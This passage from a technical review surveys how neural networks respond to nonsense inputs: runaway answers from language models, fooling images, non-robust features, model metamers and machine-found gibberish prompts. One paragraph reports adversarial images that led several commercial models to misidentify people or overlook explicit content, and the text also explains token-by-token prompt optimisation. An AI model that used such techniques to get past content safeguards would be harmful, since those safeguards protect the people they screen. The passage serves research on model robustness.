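This is weak evidence about how models behave on inputs far from their training data, because each score is an average over about 500 tokens that the model generated itself. Only the first of those tokens was predicted from the random characters alone. By the hundredth token, the input also includes 99 tokens of the model's own text, and if that text is readable, the input is no longer far from the training data.

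Distance from uniform is also an uninformative measure, because a model that had learned only how common each token is would be far from uniform too. Hryszko suggests a comparison with ordinary word frequencies but does not make it. As a rough version, if the n-th most common of 150,000 tokens has a frequency proportional to 1/n, as words in English roughly do, the score is 0.31. That is almost the same as the reported averages, so the averages alone are not evidence that the models were doing more than reproducing token frequencies.

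The scores also don't show that the models were reproducing token frequencies. A model that did so would score 0.31 at every position, but the transformers' scores had an average standard deviation of 0.44 within each response. For numbers between 0 and 1 that average 0.3, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.46, which requires every number to be 0 or 1. The models' predictions must therefore have been close to uniform at roughly two thirds of positions and almost certain at the rest. It would be very surprising for large language models to choose most of their tokens nearly at random, so the measurements may be faulty.

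### Runaway answers to near-random strings

Wu and Hilton counted rare outputs on random strings only for a single next token in very small models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied whole responses from twelve much larger models. They estimated how often a near-random string leads to an answer of at least 20,000 tokens or to extreme repetition. An answer counts as extremely repetitive if, for example, only about a fifth of its two-, three- and four-token sequences are distinct.

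Their method, RareTrap, makes strings with the help of a second model, called the surrogate. It draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses them to pick 40 points in the surrogate's embedding space:

e(k) = μ + C^(1/2) · Q · R(k) · z

Here z is the list of 200 numbers, μ is the average embedding, and C describes how the embeddings spread out around that average. Q places z in the embedding space, and R(k) rotates it differently for each position k. The method draws Q and the rotations at random once, then keeps them fixed. Each point becomes the token with the nearest embedding. The results are short strings of characters from many writing systems, with no recognisable request.

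Direct sampling would mostly produce ordinary answers, so RareTrap works in stages. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the longest tenth of the answers to the first 1,000 strings had at least 637 tokens. The method then changed the random numbers behind those strings in small steps, keeping only changes that still gave answers of at least 637 tokens, until it had a new set of 1,000 strings. The longest tenth of the new answers had at least 1,267 tokens. After another round, 93% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%. In four cases where the researchers compared the method with direct sampling, the average estimates agreed.

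### Typical and extreme answers

Typical answers were of ordinary length. Half of GPT-OSS-20B's answers to strings from the small surrogate model Qwen3-0.6B were between 231 and 527 tokens long. OLMo-3 7B's median answer to strings made from its own embeddings was only 66 tokens long.

Long answers often began sensibly. The models frequently described the input as unreadable and mentioned asking for clarification, but then kept generating text. One answer from a DeepSeek model contained the words "I'm confused" and "I think I need to stop here", followed by about 18,000 more tokens. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a polite request for clarification, labelled it final, and then redrafted it until it reached the length limit. In another answer, the same model repeated one sentence about what it could write, varying one word in it among more than 370 options, including "dragon" and "soul". Mistral 7B invented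 both sides of a conversation about American history, and OLMo-3 ended with a long run of lion emoji.

Repetitive answers weren't always long or bad. GPT-OSS-20B exceeded the repetition threshold in a 636-token answer that consisted mostly of the word "Short" and ended with a question about what the user needed. Eshra and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

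Asking for clarification is a kind of default behaviour, but it isn't the optimal constant solution. It resembles what a chat model learns to say when a user's message makes no sense. Several of the loops also developed from text the model had just written, such as a draft reply, so they don't necessarily reflect any specific meaning in the string.

### Probabilities that depend on the strings

The estimates for the twelve models vary greatly. The strings in the last column come from each model's own embeddings, except those for Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5, which come from Qwen2.5-0.5B.

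| Model | At least 20,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B strings | Extreme repetition, Qwen3-0.6B strings | At least 20,000 tokens, other strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 44.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 5.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 6.4% | 30.5% |
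| OLMo-3-7B | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.93% | 1.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.61% | 0.33% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.13% | 5.7% | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | Not tested | Not tested |

In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used the whole allowance and left no visible answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's figure is hard to compare with the others because its provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the strings.

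The smaller estimates are also imprecise. For Qwen3-14B, the estimated chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens is 0.39%, but in a separate run the estimate for at least 32,768 tokens was 0.76%. The true probability can't be higher for the longer length, since every answer of at least 32,768 tokens also has at least 20,000, so at least one of the two estimates must be far off.

The choice of strings matters more than this imprecision. Nemotron Nano's figure rises from 0.93% to 54.5% when the strings come from its own embeddings, while Mistral's falls from 9.0% to 1.9%. Length has no consistent effect either. Lengthening the strings from 20 surrogate tokens to 80, still using Qwen3-0.6B, raised the chance of a runaway answer from 13.5% to 26% for the DeepSeek model but lowered it from 1% to 0.09% for Qwen3-14B.

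The way the random points are scattered can also affect the length of a model's answer. In a test on 100 sets of random numbers, Nemotron Nano's median answer reached the limit of about 20,000 tokens when RareTrap scattered the points using the average and spread of the model's embeddings. The median was 592 tokens with a simpler projection that didn't use the embeddings.

Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the failures happen in use. The 1.8% figure for GPT-OSS-20B doesn't mean that 1.8% of all possible strings lead to runaway answers. Drawing every token with equal probability wouldn't give a model's one true failure rate either, because that is also a chosen distribution, and it depends on how the tokenizer divides up text.

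## Images optimised until people cannot recognise them

Most of the strings and noise images in the experiments so far were drawn at random. Researchers can also search for a nonsense input that produces a chosen output. Images suit this search because researchers can make a pixel slightly brighter or darker, but can only replace a token with a different one.

### Changing an image step by step

Unlike training, image optimisation keeps a network's weights fixed and adjusts the input. For each number in the image, a program calculates how much a tiny increase would raise the chosen output. It then moves all the numbers slightly in the directions that help, and repeats the step:

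x ← x + η · ∂u/∂x

Here x is the list of pixel values, u is the chosen output, such as the logit for "starfish", and η sets the size of the step.

A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels contains about 155,000 numbers. Suppose the logit has a slope of 0.01 or −0.01 with respect to each number, and the program changes each number by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the program chooses every direction to raise the logit, the total rise is 155,000 × 0.0001, or 15.5. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out and the logit typically moves by about 0.04. An optimised change can therefore reverse a network's answer even though random noise of the same strength has almost no effect.

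A search that starts from a photograph and may change it only slightly produces an adversarial example. When the search starts from noise and has no such limit, the resulting image shows what raises the chosen output most. Researchers use this method, called *feature visualisation*, to interpret networks. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares it to a neuroscience method in which experimenters look for the stimuli that make a brain cell fire most strongly.

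The article *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes this process for GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The chosen output can be a class logit or the activation of a single internal unit. Without further constraints, the search produces fine, noisy patterns that the network responds to strongly. To get a recognisable picture, researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, shift and rotate the image at random between steps, or use a second model trained on real pictures. Stronger constraints make it harder to know which parts of the picture come from the network being studied.

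With suitable constraints, optimised images can correct a wrong guess about what a unit responds to. One unit seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, but a more varied set of images suggested that it responded to fur texture. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Some units could be combined, so that optimising for a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit together gave a black and white mosaic. This resembles the combination test, but combines units inside the network instead of inputs. Other units, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and cars, had no single meaning. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

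The pictures can also mislead. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that someone with access to a network can add a circuit that makes its visualisations display arbitrary patterns without changing its accuracy on real photographs.

### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) optimised images without the constraints that make them look natural, to see how confident a classifier could become. They tested a small digit classifier and a version of AlexNet trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

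Their main method imitated evolution. A program changed an image at random, ran the network on it, and kept the new image if it scored higher than the previous best for any class. In one version, every pixel varied independently, which produced images like television static. In the other, a formula calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition. The table gives the classifiers' median confidence in the resulting images.

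| Classifier | Independent pixels | Regular patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.99% after 200 generations | 99.99% after 200 generations |
| ImageNet | 21.59% after 20,000 generations | 88.11% after 5,000 generations |

Even with independent pixels, the search found static for 45 of the 1,000 classes that the ImageNet classifier assigned to that class with at least 99% confidence. Following the slopes, as in the formula above, also produced mostly unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence.

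Many of the regular patterns contained features typical of their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Some patterns repeated one element many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the classifier's confidence a little. The classifier seems to have added up evidence from parts without requiring them to form a whole object.

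These results differ from the drift towards a default answer that Kang and colleagues measured, because a search selects exceptional inputs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier divides the entire input space among its classes, so each class gets a region much larger than the part containing real photographs. A search can find images deep inside such a region even if most strange images lie near its edge.

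To test whether the images also fooled other networks, the researchers made 1,000 images for each of two ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, the other classifier gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images. With classifiers of different designs, the figures were 20.7% for images made for GoogLeNet and tested on AlexNet, and 17.3% for the reverse. Random agreement among 1,000 classes would be about 0.1%, so the networks had learned some of the same cues. But near-certainty was mostly specific to the network used in the search, since the two classifiers of the same design both had over 99% confidence in the same label for only 6.1% of the images.

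Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with an extra class for fooling images. The digit classifier was still as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining. For the ImageNet classifier, the median confidence in images found by a new search fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But this classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the new class, so it had partly learned the style of the patterns.

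### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A search could succeed by exploiting accidents in one network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the usual search methods also exploit patterns that help classify real photographs.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. Let y be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature f is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) over real images x is above zero. It is *robust* if this average stays above zero after someone makes the most damaging small change to every image. Suppose one feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, another equals 0.05 and −0.05, and a small change to the image can shift either by 0.1. Both features separate cats from dogs perfectly in ordinary photographs, but the change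 can reverse the sign of only the second. Training for accuracy alone does not penalise a network for using that second feature.

Their main experiment tested whether such non-robust features are enough to classify real photographs:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on labelled photographs.
2. Choose a wrong label for each photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "every cat becomes a deer".
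3. Alter the photograph slightly until the classifier gives it the wrong label, and store the altered photograph with that label. To a person, it still looks like a cat.
4. Train a new network only on these seemingly mislabelled pictures, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
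| Altered, with random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with wrong labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from visible shapes would call every real cat a deer and score close to zero. Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also distinguishes real deer from other animals.

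This would also explain why adversarial examples often fool several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

### Objections to the experiment

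In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. A simple classifier restricted to such features reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs after training on the pictures with random wrong labels. When the wrong labels followed the fixed rule, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance. This leakage therefore explains part of the random-label result but not the fixed-rule result.

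Other critics accepted the result but argued that the original classifier's answers were enough to explain it. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on 18,768 unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, each with the wrong label another network had given it. The new network still classified 49.7% of test photographs correctly. Wallace also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels scored 91.04% on real digits. In both cases, the first network's answers carried information about it to the second, as in the copying experiments with noise.

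In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers replied that their account predicts this kind of copying. The second network can have a different design, so it isn't reproducing the first one's weights. Copying the first network's features would help with real photographs only if those features were useful.

An experiment in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) supports that reply but also limits the original claim. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fooled one classifier while ten others, trained from different random starts, still answered correctly. The table compares these alterations with standard ones. Both searches could change each pixel only slightly, and the wrong labels followed a fixed rule.

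| Measurement | Standard alterations | Nakkiran's alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the original classifier | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fool a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on real photographs after training on them | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the fixed wrong-label rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned from their visible content to call cats deer. It learned almost nothing about the correct classes, even though the pictures, like the standard ones, had labels from a trained classifier. Copying the classifier's answers is therefore not enough to learn the correct classes, and the patterns in the pictures matter too.

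The experiment also shows that a network can respond strongly to patterns that are useless for prediction. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. More recent work, such as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), distinguishes adversarial examples that come from useful features from those that don't, and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs".

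Non-robust features may also be useful only for some kinds of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one dataset from robust features and another from non-robust ones. They used each dataset to train networks in four ways, such as learning from labels or filling in missing parts of images. They then built a simple classifier on each network and compared its accuracy with the accuracy reached by training on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the robust features preserved at least 79% of that accuracy across all four kinds of training, while the non-robust features preserved only 31% in the worst case.

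Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for learning from labels. They extracted both robust and non-robust features from networks trained with labels, so the extraction method alone doesn't explain the difference between them. But a shortcut that works on new photographs is a real regularity in the data, and a network's response to it isn't arbitrary.

### Guessing the machine's label

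If networks use some of the same cues as people, people should be able to guess how a network labels a fooling image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested this in eight experiments, most with about 200 online participants. In the first, people saw 48 of the regular patterns made by Nguyen and colleagues, each with two labels, the network's label for that image and one from a different image in the set. People chose the network's label 74% of the time.

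For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many participants did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the average agreement from the same data.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
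| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Label the image oneself from 48 choices | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Guess the wrong label given to an altered digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with a small patch of noise | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Object with an altered surface texture | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

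The first column of percentages greatly overstates how well people agreed with the network. With 48 labels and 48 images, a participant who matched the network twice counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% on this measure. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on as many as half the images. In the version where people guessed the network's label, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, while some others, such as a pattern labelled "chain-link fence", looked like the object named.

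People's agreement with the network also depended on which alternative labels they were offered. The network labelled one image, which contained a glowing orange curve, "volcano". That label is easy to guess against random alternatives, but Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also look like a glowing curve. Over ten such images, agreement was 28.5%, compared with 49.8% for random alternatives and 25% for chance. A large drop was to be expected, because the researchers picked competing labels that matched the images. But those labels were also among the network's 1,000 classes, and it had still labelled the image "volcano" with over 99% confidence.

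People and networks therefore seem to use some of the same cues, such as colour and curvature. For a person, these cues only narrow the choice to a group of objects, while the network picks one of them with near-certainty. Zhou and Firestone suggest that this is less strange than it looks, because a classifier has to choose a label, whereas a person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one.

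People found no usable cues in some images. Dujmović and colleagues made new static-like images for AlexNet and another classifier, and people matched them to labels no better than chance. They also selected 20 images that ten networks classified with high confidence and strong agreement. When the alternatives were well matched to the images, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance. So networks can share a cue that doesn't lead people to the same answer.

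### Model metamers

A fooling image only has to produce the right output, but a *model metamer* also has to reproduce a network's internal response to a particular natural image. The term comes from research on perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers by recording a network's activations for a photograph at one layer, then adjusting random noise until it produced nearly the same activations there. In the networks they studied, everything after that layer is computed from the matched activations, so the later activations and the final label matched too.

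Metamers exist because layers discard information. For example, a unit that only adds two pixel values gives the same result for 3 and 1 as for 0 and 4, and no later layer can recover the original values from that sum. The matches Feather and colleagues found were very close but not exact, so they don't conflict with the proof that transformers almost never give two prompts identical activations.

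People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original photographs and were easy to recognise. Recognition fell with later layers and was near chance at the last ones. Many of these images looked like noise. The same thing happened with all ten standard image networks in the main tests, including some trained on much larger datasets. It also happened with networks trained without labels and, in a similar experiment, with networks that identify spoken words.

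Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of ResNet50, a standard network. Across 219 layers of various image networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were usually the ones that people recognised too. Much of what each network ignored was therefore particular to that network, because networks that all ignored the same details would have recognised one another's metamers even when people couldn't.

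Some of these network-specific differences are avoidable. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to correctly classify images altered to fool it, made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, whereas training with random alterations of the same size did not. Late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and among adversarially trained networks, those more resistant to adversarial examples did not reliably have more recognisable metamers.

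People may have private metamers too, but Feather and colleagues couldn't test this because nobody can record and match all the activity in a brain. *MAME* describes a way to search for human metamers using people's responses instead. Searches for a network's metamers also find only some of them, and may find certain kinds more easily than others.

### Shared and private patterns

Nakkiran isolated patterns specific to one network by rejecting alterations that also fooled other networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) instead searched for images that matched several networks' activations at once. This should remove many patterns specific to one network, because a change that one network ignores will often alter another's activations.

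Images from groups of convolutional networks could look natural and be recognisable even when they matched late layers. Images from groups of vision transformers did not look natural and were not recognisable. Images from adversarially trained transformers could look natural but scored low for recognisability. So even the patterns that several networks share may depend on the networks' design.

Patterns that work on only one model are evidence against a sub-language common to many models. The shared patterns fit better with structure inherited from the training data, because the clearest examples, such as red stitching or the faint patterns that distinguish deer, come from real photographs. None of these studies tested whether a "starfish" pattern and a "baseball" pattern combine into something with a predictable meaning. The text counterparts of these images allow more direct tests, because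 tokens can be swapped and joined.

Shared patterns also occur in recent commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images to mislead publicly available versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. The same images misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or overlook explicit content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Different companies trained these models, so the common patterns probably come from similar images or training methods. However, people can still recognise the original subjects in the altered images, so these results are better evidence of how models respond to small changes in familiar inputs than of how they respond to static.

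Altering an image can also have effects that don't appear in a model's answer. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes small image changes that target estimates of a model's confidence, including estimates calculated from its activations. The tests covered four models that answer questions about images, including Gemma-3-12B, and required each answer to stay exactly the same. A repetition test that compares only answers would miss such a change.

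## Machine-found prompts that look like gibberish

Because a program can't adjust a token gradually as it can a pixel, most searches for text change a string one token at a time. They begin with a string of fixed length and a target output, then repeat these steps:

1. For each position, use the slopes of the target's probability to estimate which replacement tokens would raise it most.
2. Make a batch of new strings, each with one of these replacements at one position.
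3. Run the model on every string in the batch and measure how probable the target is.
4. Keep the string that makes the target most probable.

Step 3 is necessary because slopes describe the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues searched for ten-token prompts this way, testing 256 strings per round for up to 50 rounds, or at most 12,800 of about 10⁴⁷ possible strings.

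### Why the results are unreadable

The search scores a string q only by P(a | q), the probability that the model gives to the target answer a after that string. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, blame this score for the gibberish. It ignores how likely q is as a piece of text, and unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones. Their remedy adds a second term:

score = log P(a | q) + log P(q)

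By Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of the answer given a prompt by the prompt's own probability as text ranks prompts by how probable they are given the answer. Suppose a readable question gives the answer a probability of 0.2 and a garbled string gives it 0.6. The usual search, which uses only these probabilities, ranks the garbled string higher. But if the question has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ as text and the garbled string 10⁻⁴⁵, the question's combined score is about 3 × 10²⁹ times higher.

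They also replaced the search method. The new one starts from a readable question written by a model trained to work backwards from answers. It then swaps, inserts and deletes tokens, favouring those that fit the neighbouring text, and sometimes accepts a worse prompt to avoid getting stuck. On a set of factual questions, using a Llama model with a billion weights, this produced much more readable prompts than the usual search. These prompts made the answers only slightly less probable than the real questions did, while the usual search's unreadable prompts made them more probable.

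Even with the second term added, the usual search still turned random starting strings into text far less natural than the real questions. Melamed and colleagues had tried a similar penalty, and their prompts contained fewer strange tokens but imitated the original prompts less well. So gibberish is partly a result of the search method, and readable prompts that produce the same answers often exist.

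The search also tends to pick rare tokens. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) compared machine-found and plain prompts for Pythia-1.4B and for a small model they had trained on simple children's stories. The machine-found prompts used tokens that were rarer in the training text, and used them more evenly. On a scale where 1 means every token occurs equally often, they scored 0.90 for the story model and 0.93 for Pythia, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for plain prompts.

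They suggest that rare tokens give the search a stronger signal because training has adjusted them less. A simpler explanation is that most tokens in any vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will mostly pick rare ones. Tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary would also score close to 1, so the statistics don't show that rare tokens have special effects.

### Evil twins

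Instead of aiming at one fixed answer, Melamed and colleagues tried to reproduce a plain prompt's whole range of answers. George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models* describes this as treating a prompt as a distribution over possible answers. They sampled 100 answers d₁ to d₁₀₀ from the plain prompt and searched for a string p that minimised

L(p) = −Σ log P(dᵢ | p).

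Minimising L(p) also minimises the estimated KL divergence between the two prompts' answers. The estimate is L(p) divided by 100, plus a term that depends only on the plain prompt and so doesn't affect which string is best.

For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same 100 answers and asked it to guess the prompt. Lower divergences in the table mean closer imitation.

| Plain prompt | Evil twin | Divergence of twin | Divergence of GPT-4's guess |
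|---|---|---|---|
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 | 19.4 |
| Describe the star formation process. | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 | 16.3 |

A divergence of 3.7 means a typical answer to the plain prompt is about 40 times less probable after the twin. For GPT-4's guess about soil, the factor is about 270 million. These factors cover whole answers, so the difference at each token is much smaller.

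The soil example also shows why a garbled string can work better than a fluent one. GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", drops the request for two ways. The twin contains "aerate", "soil", "ways" and "két", Hungarian for "two". Some of the apparent gibberish is ordinary vocabulary from several languages. Another twin, for a question about problems with AI, includes "problem", "caused" and "AI", along with the Spanish word for "there is" and most of the Russian word for "which".

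Across 100 instructions for Vicuna-7B, searches that began with arbitrary tokens beat GPT-4's guess in 54% of cases, while searches that began with GPT-4's guess beat it in 92%. The best twins therefore started as readable English, so it isn't surprising that some English words remain in them. For some prompts, the search found no close twin.

A low divergence is better evidence of repetition than a single matching answer, because the score covers many sampled answers. But the repetition test also requires varying the text around the twins, which Melamed and colleagues didn't do.

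A low divergence can also come from shared punctuation rather than shared meaning. In the later study, Melamed and colleagues deleted each token of a prompt in turn and measured how much the model's answers changed. One plain sentence for the story model was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its twin began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and also ended with a full stop. Deleting the twin's full stop produced a divergence of 16.23, while no other token produced more than 2.75. The full stop mattered most in the plain sentence too, at 14.80, but "Tom" came second at 7.65. The twin also contains "Tom", yet deleting the name there had almost no effect. The two prompts were similar partly because both ended with a full stop, which led the model to start a new sentence.

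### Twins on other models

Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of the twin prompts found using Vicuna-7B to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B itself. GPT-4 then rated from 1 to 3 how well each response answered the original plain prompt. In 13 of the 14 models, more than half of the twins earned the top rating.

| Model | Twins with the top rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 71 |
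| GPT-4 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 |

The Vicuna-7B figure is the best baseline, because 29 of the twins missed the top rating even on that model, which the search had used. Compared with that baseline, the twins did only slightly worse on several other models.

The prompts do carry over to other models, but this result is better evidence for inherited structure than for a code specific to Vicuna-7B. Such a code should work best on Vicuna-7B, whereas Gemini Pro did slightly better. A more capable model would be expected to do well if the task is to recognise "aerate soil" among gibberish. The same models weren't given a control, such as the plain prompts with their words shuffled, so the ratings don't show how much the search itself contributed.

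They also compared Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. These searches started from arbitrary tokens. Twins transferred very well from larger models to smaller ones, but less well from smaller to larger.

### Questions about unreadable passages

Duan and colleagues ran a harder test of whether such strings carry information. They searched for unreadable versions of short passages, scoring each string by the probability that two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, would translate it back into the original passage. The search began with the passage's words in random order, mixed with exclamation marks.

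They then asked seven models questions in plain English about the strings. One set of 100 passages contained invented facts, such as a new packaging scheme at a company that doesn't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other set contained 100 easy arithmetic problems. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged separately over the two models used in the search and the five others.

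| Version of the passage | Invented facts, search models | Invented facts, other models | Arithmetic, search models | Arithmetic, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled words plus symbols | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Machine-found string | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

Although the search used only translation, the strings also worked for question answering. On other models, which were not used in the search, they beat the shuffled words by 26 or 27 percentage points. The strings still worked when the question came in a separate message after the model had acknowledged the passage. In that format, the other models scored 0.86 on invented facts and 0.51 on arithmetic.

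The evidence is mixed on whether the strings work best on the models used to find them. On invented facts, these search models kept 97% of their plain-text score and the other models kept 82%, so the strings may have been partly tuned to the search models. On arithmetic, the search models kept only 42% and the others 61%, which suggests that general skill at reading damaged text mattered more there.

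One of the arithmetic passages reads "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its unreadable version keeps the content words "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar" and "arms", along with all three numbers, and adds "algebra dinner!" and scraps of computer code.

To check whether keywords alone were enough, Duan and colleagues kept only the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens in each plain passage that most influenced the model. Even the 70% versions scored only 0.12 to 0.25 on arithmetic, while the machine-found strings scored 0.41 to 0.75 on the same four models. But the shortened passages had lost necessary facts, which makes the comparison unfair. For example, the 70% version of the starfish problem drops the number 14, so nobody could solve it. The shuffled version is a better baseline because it keeps every word. Its low scores show that the search improved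 on a bag of keywords, perhaps by finding arrangements that made clear which number belonged to which noun.

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably keep tokens from the original. Strings found without those tokens worked much less well, which is evidence against the idea of a sub-language. The paper's measurements inside the models also suggest that a model's interpretation of such a string depends partly on the question that follows, so the string may not have a fixed meaning.

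### Training on unreadable text

Duan and colleagues tested whether training on unreadable prompts helps models with unreadable prompts they haven't seen, much as studying a foreign language helps a person with new sentences. They trained four models on unreadable versions of 1,333 arithmetic problems, paired with worked solutions in plain English, then tested them on unreadable versions of 654 other problems.

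| Form of the problems in training | Accuracy on new unreadable problems |
|---|---|
| Machine-found strings | 31.8% |
| Plain text | 20.6% |
| Nothing | 14.5% |
| Random tokens | 11.9% |

Machine-found strings therefore have something in common that a model can learn from examples. The model could be learning a vocabulary, in which certain odd tokens regularly stand for certain ideas, or a general skill, such as ignoring fragments of code and reassembling the remaining words. The experiment did not include a group trained on shuffled problems with random symbols. Such a group would help separate these explanations, because its training would teach the skill but not the vocabulary.

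In a second experiment, they replaced 1,000 general instructions with unreadable versions, kept the answers in plain English, and trained three models on the pairs. A judge model chose these models' responses over those of models trained on the plain instructions 47% to 52% of the time. On a separate set of benchmarks, Llama-3-70B scored 0.760 after training on the plain instructions, 0.748 after training on the unreadable ones, and 0.627 when random tokens replaced the instructions. The unreadable instructions kept most of the information that made the plain ones useful for training. Surviving keywords could explain this, as with the passages.

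### Taking short prompts apart

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues studied shorter strings, which leave less room for keywords, and worked out what each token did. They took fragments of Wikipedia averaging 39 tokens, recorded how Pythia-6.9B continued them, and searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuation. They kept 208 successful prompts, whose continuations averaged 8.4 tokens. By the many-strings argument, we would expect tens of millions of ten-token strings to produce a given continuation of that length by chance, so how the prompts are built is more interesting evidence than the fact that they exist.

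One prompt reads roughly "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat embry" and ends with an opening quotation mark. The model continues, "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The original text referred to a film critic and also ended with an opening quotation mark.

They first deleted tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same. In the film example, they could remove "proper", "SP", "184" and "Mat", leaving "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and the quotation mark. They could shorten 73.2% of the prompts this way, by 2.6 tokens on average, so about 20% of all tokens were unnecessary. Numbers, punctuation and fragments of code made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of the tokens that remained. Much of the strange-looking text is therefore padding, which is there because the search has to fill exactly ten positions.

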